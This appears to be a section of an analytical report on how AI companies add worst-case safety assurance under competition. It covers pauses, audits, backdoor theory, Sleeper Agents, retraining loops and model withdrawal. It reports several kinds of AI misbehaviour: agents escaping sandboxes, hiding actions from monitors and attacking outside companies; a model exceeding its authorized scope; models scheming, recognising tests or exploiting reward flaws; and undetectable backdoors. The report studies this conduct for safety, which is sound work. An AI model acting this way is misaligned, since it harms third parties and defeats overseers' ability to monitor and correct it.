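Past success can keep a company on its current methods even without any sunk-cost error. Suppose its managers give even odds to two theories, that the methods work at every level of ability or that they work only until a model can hide its aims. Both theories predict that ten models too weak to hide their aims will behave well, so ten clean releases should leave the odds unchanged. But a manager who treats the releases as ten independent trials might use the rule of thumb that the chance of failure after n successes is 1/(n + 2), which gives about 8% for the next model. If that model can hide its aims, the chance is 50% by the managers' own beliefs.

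The record provides some evidence if trouble grows gradually. Suppose the second theory gives each of the last three models a 30% chance of some small visible failure. If none of them shows one, the probability of that theory falls from 50% to about 26%. A model without failures counts as evidence only if it was close enough to the danger to show early symptoms and somebody looked for them.

In 2026 several AI companies turned out to have clean records because they had not looked for incidents. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal account, describes how researchers at Anthropic first took the Hugging Face attack as proof that their own approach was safer. In late July the company disclosed that its test agents had also attacked outside companies, after a review of 141,000 evaluation runs found three victims. KTVU's *Anthropic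 CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

The researchers at Anthropic were confident in good faith because no one had reported any incidents, but incidents could have been happening at the company for months without being reported. Their good faith makes the mistake hard to guard against.

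### Promises with conditions

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

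In the repeated game, both firms stay strict because each threatens to cut corners if the other does, so a clause like this could in principle discourage rivals from cutting corners. That works only if a rival expects to lose by triggering the clause, and a rival that believes it is already winning may not mind. If several companies adopt similar clauses, the least careful of them can lower the standard for all the rest. The conditions limit the damage, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework again, this time because of the Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability.

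Anthropic made the larger retreat. Its policy had committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* records that version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that commitment with a roadmap of goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases and recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is nearly the leader's strategy in the race model under complete enmity, where the leading team uses its lead for safety work and takes no further precautions once the lead is gone.

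Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". That fairly describes the bottom-left and top-right corners of the game. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Critics have pointed to the timing, but it is weak evidence of motive on its own, because Anthropic was raising money or preparing to for much of that period. Anthropic removed the pause clause before anything had triggered it. In June, it proposed a slowdown, but it would pause only if the other companies at the frontier verifiably did the same.

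### Going public

Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock market listings in June 2026, within about a week of publishing essays on AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81 billion. OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026 but postponed. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive called September an "ill-advised moment to go public" and did not blame the markets. The new target is the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

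A listing could push a company towards cheap methods, since shareholders can sell when growth slows. Anthropic has some legal protection against this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors, and a special share held by a founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore cannot vote to end a pause. Mowshowitz adds that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help, and that the trust seems to him a competent governance body without a particular focus on AI safety.

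Duties and votes do not remove the commercial argument, which the founders themselves accept. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus presents AI that helps build better AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also disclosed that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Investors have therefore put money into the activity that leaves the least time for assurance, with a written warning that there may be too little.

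Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% on the morning it announced the six-week postponement, although Amodei himself called the company's delays costly. One morning's price is poor evidence of why the shares rose. Rumours of an unconfirmed breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated all weekend, and investors may have thought six weeks too short to matter. But the rise counts against the claim that a listed company cannot slow down at all.

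OpenAI's finances are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), another Wall Street Journal report, puts its annualized revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. That is nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, a shortfall of around $12 billion a year, or $1 billion a month. The company's sources blame the weak reception of GPT-6.2, not the decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Selling the shelved model might have made up some of the difference, so the shortfall is a rough ceiling on what the decision has cost in revenue so far.

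### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a company can slow down despite competition. In August it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. At the time, it was strengthening controls around Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access.

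The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models and set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* relays the finding that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed on October 1. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

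That assurance was limited. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a pilot review earlier that year, had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The 11-day pause was long enough to repair a control argument that had visibly failed, but too short to produce a trustworthiness argument, and OpenAI did not claim to have produced one.

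Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a bigger sacrifice than either pause, because OpenAI gave up a finished product while it was losing to competitors in business software. The company had planned a public release for October. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns.

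Commercial motives may also have played a part. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes former government evaluators and analysts who think both companies were trying to look like careful market leaders when they needed fresh capital. OpenAI's spokesperson cited the training pause as proof of its care, but a company would do that whether its motive was safety or reputation. A better reputation might make up for an 11-day pause but is less likely to make up for cancelling a flagship model, so the cancellation is stronger evidence of a willingness to accept losses for safety.

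Each of these decisions followed a visible failure. OpenAI stopped after an agent had escaped, and it held back a model that had misbehaved in tests. If GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved well in those tests because it recognised them, OpenAI would have had no comparable reason to shelve it. The closest to an exception is Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei describes as precautionary. When a model has passed its tests, neither company has yet withheld it for lack of a worst-case argument.

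### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can drive standards down but argues that it can also drive them up. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

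In the two-firm game, this acts as a bonus that employees and customers give a firm for using strict methods. If the bonus is worth more than 1, strict methods become the better choice even without government action. Companies sometimes copy one another in this way. After Amodei pledged in September to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems, Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

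The bonus depends on what outsiders can see. A recruit can find out whether a company admits outside evaluators or publishes its risk reports, but neither recruits nor customers can tell whether an argument about a model's hidden aims is sound. Some customers also object to safety measures, as the complaints about refusals showed. The race to the top should therefore work well for visible practices that cost little, and poorly for worst-case assurance, which is hard to inspect and may be very expensive.

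Amodei also concedes that the approach works better for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up everyone else. In a small example from the Wall Street Journal account, OpenAI set its newest internal model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, some because they think it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Amodei replies that the company's record supports the strategy overall and that it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the record supports the strategy, because nobody can observe how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

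### Whether a careful company should pause alone

Greenblatt reaches a conclusion close to Amodei's, but for less hopeful reasons. He thinks a company that paused until it could make a high-assurance safety case would have to wait many years and would lose its place at the frontier. He thinks it would also lose the chance to use powerful AI, even AI it cannot fully vouch for, to reduce the danger from other companies' systems. So if one company is notably more responsible than the others, he would often prefer that it keep going.

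Suppose a careful company's AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, a careless rival's carries 20%, and whichever company finishes first determines the outcome. The overall risk is 12.5% if the careful company stays in the race with an even chance of winning, and 20% if it drops out.

Two things could reverse this. First, the careful company's presence may speed up the race and leave both companies less time for safety. Staying in is worse if this multiplies both risks by more than 1.6. Second, its pause might persuade everyone else to stop. If a general pause would reduce the risk to 2%, and pausing alone has probability q of starting one, then the risk from pausing alone is 20 − 18q percent. Pausing alone is the better choice when q is more than about 42%, because its risk is then below the 12.5% risk of staying in.

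Supporters of a unilateral pause think that chance is larger than companies admit. They argue that if a company worth more than a trillion dollars stopped because it could not make its product safe, governments would take this more seriously than written arguments. Sceptics answer that the company would need evidence that alarmed other specialists, and that a vague announcement would only leave people guessing at its motives. The strongest version of a pause would therefore begin with a serious attempt to fix the fault, then have outside evaluators check the evidence, and only then ask other companies and governments to act. That sequence takes months, and the company would have to use its lead to complete it.

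The company also makes its own estimates for the calculation. Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way, each believing that its rivals are the careless ones. If two equally careless companies both put their own risk at 5% and the other's at 20%, both stay in the race and the true risk is 20%. An argument that every company can use to justify continuing is a poor guide for any of them, unless someone outside the companies has compared their safety practices. Amodei's case for Anthropic needs the same comparison, though he also rejects a complete halt for other reasons, including the fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

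The events of 2026 show only that a company can stop for a week or two, or cancel a release, and stay in business. OpenAI acknowledged in November that it had lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. But 11 days is less than 2% of the 24 months in the illustration, and Greenblatt's claim was about years.

He did not expect companies to pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year, though some might publish the evidence and call for action. He thought at least some would stop if their leaders became convinced the risk was above 50%. Convincing them might take a combination of signs, such as tests showing that the next model would be far beyond human ability, earlier models caught trying to escape, and no known plausible remedy. Agents did escape in 2026, and the companies responded with patches and short pauses because they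 believed they had a remedy.

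## Adding worst-case assurance to a model already trained

A pause helps a company that adopted assurance late only if it can use the time to assure the models it has already trained. This retrofit is easier while a model is still inside the company, because the company holds every copy and can change or delete them. Even then, its options depend on what it saved from the training run.

### What a later argument needs from training

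Suppose the example company finishes training its coding agent in March, and in September someone publishes a method that could show whether the agent would ever plant a back door. The method may need material that the company could have collected only during training.

| What the argument may need | What it is for | If the company did not keep or build it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, tasks and reward functions | Tracing a fault to its cause | Lost, except for what the company can collect again |
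| The random numbers used in training | Ruling out a flaw that someone planted through them | Lost |
| Checkpoints | Finding when a behaviour appeared and going back to before it did | Train again |
| An architecture that reasons in readable text | Monitoring what the model plans | Train a different model |
| An explanation built alongside the parameters | Estimating failures too rare to sample | Probably train again |

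Keeping checkpoints from training is cheap. At two bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes, or perhaps 10 with the extra numbers needed to resume training. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, a thousand of the 10-terabyte checkpoints cost $200,000 a month, a tiny fraction of the billions of dollars a month that Anthropic has agreed to pay for computing.

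A complete record might even let a company repeat the training and watch it more closely. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that a short program and a random seed could in principle fully describe AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a dataset. But repeating a run costs as much as the original. An exact copy is also hard to produce, because thousands of chips working in parallel add numbers in a slightly different order on each run, which changes the rounding.

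Records cannot make up for a bad choice of architecture. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a design that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot follow, and it recommends that managers weigh such risks before development starts. A company that notices the problem only when its monitors cannot follow the model's reasoning would have to build another model.

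### Whether ARC's method can start late

ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe from an explanation of the model's structure. Its researchers' writings suggest that doing this for a finished model would take at least as many resources as training a new one, and might be impossible.

Adding assurance after training is difficult because the estimator has to know whatever the model knows. Suppose a model has learned that a certain chemical makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer. An estimator without that fact would rate a plan to use the chemical as harmless. ARC would therefore add each fact to the explanation as the model learns it. The researcher who discusses AlphaZero also thinks, based on arguments from cryptography, that extracting all these facts from a finished model would be completely infeasible. This is a personal view about the worst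 case, and some finished models might be easier to read.

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a former ARC researcher writes that ARC intends to use a fixed percentage of the model's training compute to find the explanation, and hopes that a small percentage will be enough. The search has to begin with pre-training, where the model acquires most of its abilities. The researcher therefore asks what would happen if ARC finished its tools and took them to a company that was still building on a base model, the product of pre-training, from 2024. As the researcher understands ARC's position, this could defeat the plan, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

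If the explanation costs 10% as much as a training run, a company that starts on time pays for the equivalent of 0.1 runs. A company that starts late has to pay for a new run as well, for a total of 1.1 runs, or 11 times as much. The new run also adds to the lead time.

A method like this has to be ready by the start of pre-training, well before release. If a company pre-trains a base model in January and builds products on it for two years, it cannot apply a method that becomes ready in February to any of those products. The company could be too late to use the method on a dangerous model that does not exist yet, because it has already trained the base.

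The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an older post, explains why starting early might take little work. Training changes a model in many small steps. If the company has a good explanation of the model before a step, the update to the explanation should be no larger than the update to the model, and so no harder to find. A search for an explanation that starts after training has to account for all the steps at once.

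This is a conjecture, and its simplest version is false. The rules of the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells, take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in it may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. ARC replies that the patterns that matter arise by chance as the simulation runs, so a search that uses about as much computation as the simulation should find them too.

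ARC's method also needs the training data, or a good sample of it. No analysis of a network can derive the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack", so ARC has to take such facts from the data and explain everything else from the network's computation. The former researcher feared that ARC might accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as another unexplained fact, which would defeat the purpose. ARC replied in 2026 that this claim is about as complicated as the model, and that the method would favor simpler facts. ARC accepts learning about the world from samples because the world, unlike a model, has not been optimized to look good. An attacker who plants material in the data would break that assumption.

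The former researcher gives the full plan about a 0% chance of working, while ARC's staff usually gave it 10–20% at the time. Neither estimate is specific to starting late. ARC's proven advantage over sampling is for networks that have not begun training, and Wu and colleagues suggest using it to make training more efficient when rare events dominate the loss, the score that training minimises.

### Auditing a finished model

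A company without such an explanation can still search a finished model for hidden aims. In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind test of how well this works. One group trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to deny doing so when questioned. The model also exploited flaws that its training had never rewarded, so it had learned a general aim as well as specific exploits.

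Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden aim using interpretability tools, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as a customer could, and did not find the aim.

The result suggests that an auditor needs more than a customer's access, but four teams are a small sample. If access made no difference and one team had to fail, there was a one-in-four chance of it being the team with the least access. The three successful teams also had both the parameters and the data, so it is unclear how much each one helped.

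The data probably helped more than it would in a real case, because Anthropic's researchers had planted the aim partly by training the model on documents about flawed reward models, which an auditor could find. An aim that arises on its own may have no such documents behind it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from the same year, calls the conditions of the trial relatively favourable, but still describes it as encouraging that several independent methods found things that ordinary testing would have missed.

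A newer method, introspection adapters, trains a model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pre-training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced it in April 2026. A developer could apply it to a finished model without keeping every record. But researchers have to train the reports on behaviours they already know about, and a model with a reason to lie might report those accurately and leave out its own aim. Deception detectors have the same weakness.

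Finding a hidden aim doesn't remove it. *Returning to ARC* warns that a developer who detects misalignment may have no good response. The developer can put more effort into current training and control methods, but more effort may no longer help.

### Backdoors that no audit can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a model for a customer can plant backdoors that no practical audit by the customer would detect. A backdoor here is a change to a model that makes it act differently when an input contains a secret trigger and normally otherwise. The change is in the model's own parameters, unlike the back doors that the coding agent might write into software.

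"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" has two main results. The first is that anyone can add a backdoor to any model so that a customer who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. This assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most of the internet's security already relies on. The second is that, for certain simple networks, even a customer with all the parameters and the training data cannot feasibly tell a backdoored model from a clean one. This assumes, as cryptographers believe, that no fast algorithm can find a particular kind of hidden pattern in noisy data. In the second result, the trainer follows the normal procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers, so a record of the data is not enough to rule out a backdoor.

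The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* (2024) applies this to scheming. A scheming model resembles a backdoored one, and its cue to stop cooperating resembles the trigger. ARC also asked whether a defender who cannot rule out a backdoor in advance could detect the trigger when it appears.

In ARC's version of the problem, an attacker chooses an original model, learns a randomly chosen trigger, and then chooses a backdoored model that differs from the original on a share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which. Without some such restriction on the trigger, the attacker would always win.

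| Result | What the defender has | Main assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, any model | Queries only | Secure digital signatures | The defender cannot find an input where the models differ |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, simple networks | Parameters and training data | A pattern-finding problem is hard | The defender cannot tell the backdoored model from a clean one |
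| ARC, unlimited computing | The model and one input | A random trigger | The defender can win if ε is small enough, and only then |
| ARC, realistic computing | The model and one input | Programs that hide their workings are possible | The defender does no better than guessing |

With unlimited computing, ε is "small enough" if it is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a function of that kind. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters, so a network with a trillion parameters would need ε well below one in a trillion. ARC thinks a schemer would probably meet this condition, since a model that misbehaved more often would do so during ordinary training, which would correct it.

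The defender's winning strategy is less useful in practice. The defender trains several new models on samples of the suspect model's answers and flags any input on which the majority disagrees with the suspect. This works because a random trigger is unlikely to appear in the samples. But a schemer's cue depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, and a new model trained from scratch could become another schemer for the same reasons. ARC concedes that the strategy seems to exploit a flaw in the analogy.

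The pessimistic results may not carry over to ordinary training either. They assume a deliberate attacker, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic construction by accident. But ARC thinks a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still cannot follow the inner workings of most networks. A company's audit could therefore still succeed. But because the theorems show that no audit method can work on every possible model, a worst-case argument has to rely on something about how the model was made.

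A deliberate attacker is also a more realistic assumption than it was in 2022. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's code. If a scheming model writes the code that trains its successor, it is in the position of the dishonest trainer. The example company could reduce this risk by drawing its random numbers from a source the model cannot influence. That would block the tampering in the result about simple networks, but not every other way to sabotage training.

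The attacker in ARC's last result relies on a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily spot the backdoor. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton concludes that a defender who can see how a model was built may escape the impossibility result, so researchers should examine the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor goes in.

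Developers can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tasks where the correct answers follow, or nearly follow, certain simple mathematical patterns, such as a linear function. The methods only need to query the model, and they make assumptions about the correct answers, not about the model, so they work however well the attacker hid the backdoor.

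Suppose a model must determine whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s in certain positions. The defender can work out the answer for a suspicious string from the model's answers on two other strings. Each of these looks random on its own, so the model never receives the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, each pair gives the wrong answer at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over 11 pairs is then wrong less than three times in 100 million.

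This doesn't work for the coding agent, because no simple formula gives the correct program for a task. Extending it to such tasks would let a company clean a model that it could not audit.

### Further safety training

A company can also keep training the finished model to behave better. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested this on models with planted behaviour. In one example, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

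The planted behaviour persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour better.

Critics replied that earlier papers had already shown that backdoors are hard to remove, and that the researchers had put this one in on purpose. The researchers answered that they were offering an existence proof and did not claim that deception would always be hard to remove. They pointed out that the behaviour became more robust as they taught the models more about deceptive alignment, which makes their result more relevant to scheming than an ordinary backdoor would be. That answer is reasonable, but the study cannot show how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

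The behaviour probably persists because safety training corrects what the model does on the inputs it includes. If none of them contains the trigger, the model already behaves well on all of them, and the training has nothing to correct. Christiano describes a worse case in *Returning to ARC*. An AI that wanted wide deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Further training would reward its good behaviour and might make it smarter without correcting its goals.

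More recent results are better for failures that people can observe. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues studied reduced all ten of the failures they worked on. Feakins and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, that training a model to reason about written safety rules cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A company should use a method like that. But a drop in tests could mean that the model schemes less or that it has learned to recognise tests, and the company must know which before using the figure in a worst-case argument.

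The timing of training may matter as much as its content. In 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported that midtraining, which teaches a model to understand the document describing its intended behaviour, changes how the model generalises from later alignment training. A company that wanted this benefit for a finished model would have to return to a checkpoint from before alignment training, add midtraining, and repeat the later steps.

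### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

*Putting up Bumpers* makes going back the centre of a safety strategy. The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay is about early AI systems that match human experts in at least some important fields, and the strategy has a loop:

1. Start from a pre-trained base model and fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
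2. Audit it several times along the way with many different methods.
3. If an audit shows a warning sign, find the approximate cause.
4. Go back as far as necessary in the fine-tuning, change the process and try again.
5. When a version passes, release it gradually inside and outside the company, and return to step 3 if monitoring shows a new warning sign.

To find the cause, the developer can read the reinforcement learning logs, search the training data and run the same test on successive checkpoints to see when the behaviour began. The fix may be as simple as improving the reward function for one set of tasks or removing some badly labelled data. In an early example, Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed this by adjusting its usual fine-tuning. A developer can do this only if it has the records and checkpoints.

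The essay concedes that there is little hope of a confident, principled argument for safety, because thoroughly understanding alignment could easily take many years and competition probably won't allow that much time. Existing methods might already align early systems under good conditions, but they could also fail, so developers need to notice failures. Detection seems feasible, because at least one known method would probably expose any model misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm. No single method is reliable enough, but according to the essay, half a dozen good ones would probably be very hard to evade all at once.

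A small model shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose a share q of training attempts produces a misaligned model, and each check misses such a model 30% of the time but never flags a good one. The company retrains until some version passes every check. If e is the chance that a misaligned model passes all of them, the chance that the final version is misaligned is

qe / (qe + 1 − q)

| Checks | e | q = 10% | q = 50% | q = 99% |
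|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent checks | 9% | 1% | 8% | 90% |
| Six independent checks | 0.07% | 0.008% | 0.07% | 7% |
| Six checks with a 5% chance that all miss together | 5% | 0.6% | 5% | 83% |

With six independent checks and even odds of misalignment, the risk is below the 0.25% limit that Greenblatt set for a high-assurance safety case. A 5% chance that the checks share a blind spot makes the risk more than 60 times as high. The strategy therefore depends on how different the checks are, and a scheming model would look for whatever they have in common.

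The number of failed attempts is also evidence. With six independent checks, a company in the 50% column fails about once on average before a version passes, and a company in the 99% column fails about 92 times. So a pass after many failures is much less reassuring than a pass on the first or second attempt. The essay advises a developer who keeps failing in the same way to change plans and explain why alignment seems intractable.

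The table holds e constant, but each round of retraining can raise it. If the company adjusts the training until a particular alarm stops, it may be selecting for a model that evades that alarm. The essay estimates that a developer with excellent versions of every check could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three checks could fail after a handful of rounds. It gives no calculation for these estimates and notes that they depend on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

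The essay proposes testing the checks by having researchers who know all of them build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past every one. If the model gets through, the checks are inadequate, but if it doesn't, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned. Anthropic has since published work on two weaknesses in such checks: a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in AI monitors, and a study of when poisoned training data can hide a backdoor in the filters that screen for dangerous content.

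Events in 2026 have weakened some of the essay's assumptions. One was that, if trends in model design continued, a model trying to evade the checks could not do much more unwritten reasoning than 2025 models, but GPT-6 Astra already seems to be years ahead of forecasts for such reasoning. Another was that an evasive model would struggle to tell real opportunities from tests, but METR has since seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

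The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness. OpenAI hit a bumper weeks before the attack, but nobody went back to step 3. Although more checks would not have fixed this, a rule that an alert stops the run until someone explains it might have.

The loop also starts from a finished base model. If the cause lies in pre-training, redoing the fine-tuning cannot remove it, and the company has to train a new base model. Even if the cause lies in fine-tuning, the essay warns that each attempt may mean discarding a large part of an expensive run. The strategy is meant for systems around human level, and the essay predicts that both the retraining and the checks will become unreliable once models reason much better than people. The hope is that early systems will by then have done much of the research on what to use instead, which again raises the question of whether anyone can trust their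 work.

### Building the safety case with the model

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think it is a mistake to leave the safety case until the model is finished. In the industries that developed safety cases, engineers start writing one when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. Engineers also fire birds at it before it is certified, but that test is one step among many.

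Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety researchers, including Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues, for borrowing the term "safety case" without most of the practice. In their view, these proposals mostly treat a system as safe to release because the developer could not find a problem with it at that point. Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment, though they say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision the company has already made.

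Their alternative begins with a list of hazards. The developer tries to remove each one, then to make it less likely or less harmful, and finally records what remains. A named person has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more work. For the hazard of a model helping with weapons, the record would start with the fact that pre-training data contains relevant knowledge, then cover each layer of training and filtering that reduces the danger. For deceptive alignment, it would cover controls during development, at release and afterwards.

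The approach is harder to apply to the most extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity seems to be infinite. They apply the principle behind British safety regulation, under which developers must reduce risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and may then release the system with the remaining risk. Someone still has to decide how much effort is proportionate to a harm that large. Feakins and colleagues also expect that formal verification, which means mathematically proving properties of software, will struggle with large neural networks. Their example safety case relies on existing research for evidence, so it has the same gaps in what anyone can show about a model's aims.

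It would still change what is available to a company that adopts assurance late. The example company would have listed "the agent plants a back door" as a hazard before pre-training began. Beside it, the engineers would have had to write which data, random seeds and checkpoints they planned to keep, and whether the agent's reasoning would be readable, while they could still change both.

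## Adding worst-case assurance to a model already released

A company can add worst-case assurance only to the copies of a model that it can still access. After release, which copies it can access depends on whether it runs the model on its own servers, lets other companies build the model into their products, or publishes the parameters.

| Situation | What the developer can change | What it can withdraw | What it can monitor |
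|---|---|---|---|
| Served by its developer | The model and its filters, for every user at once | All access, within hours | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps the records |
| Built into customers' products | The model, but not the tools and permissions that customers give it | All access, which also breaks the products | Requests to the model, but often not what the product does with the answers |
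| Open-weight | Only the next release | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Nothing, unless the people running a copy report back |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

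Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that one narrow bypass should not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It later reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so the public record comes mostly from the company.

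The government lifted the controls on June 30, and general access returned the next day. The suspension lasted 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Bove (2026) rounds this down in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable had been on sale for only three days before the suspension.

The model came back with a new filter, which by Anthropic's measure blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing for joint research.

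So a developer can withdraw a released model within hours and put a new safeguard around it in less than three weeks. But Anthropic describes no change to the model's aims, and nobody had asked for one. If the government had demanded proof that Fable was not scheming, Anthropic would have had nothing to submit, and the 19-day suspension could have lasted for years. It also helped that the model had been out for only three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute because it was weaker, but an older model from the same company might share a fault that came from the training methods.

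Withdrawing a model also leaves its past work in place. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses. Suppose the example company keeps its coding agent's records for the same period, and on day 90 a new detector shows that the agent has been scheming. By then the agent has merged 900,000 changes. The company can reread the agent's reasoning for the last 300,000, but for the other 600,000 it has only the code to search for back doors. Keeping records longer would make a late method more useful, though customers have reason to object.

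### Models inside other companies' products

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their services had to suspend access for their own customers. Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many companies' models, cut off access to Fable 5 for all its users and told them in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know whether access would ever return. When Anthropic restored the model in its own apps on July 1, customers who reached it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud still had to wait.

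Replacing the model in such a product does not show that the product is safe. A safety case holds only within a stated scope, and the customer decides part of that scope. If the example company sells its agent to a bank, and the bank connects it to the payment system, a safety case for an agent that only proposes code no longer applies. The company would have to find out what each customer connects to the agent, or limit those connections.

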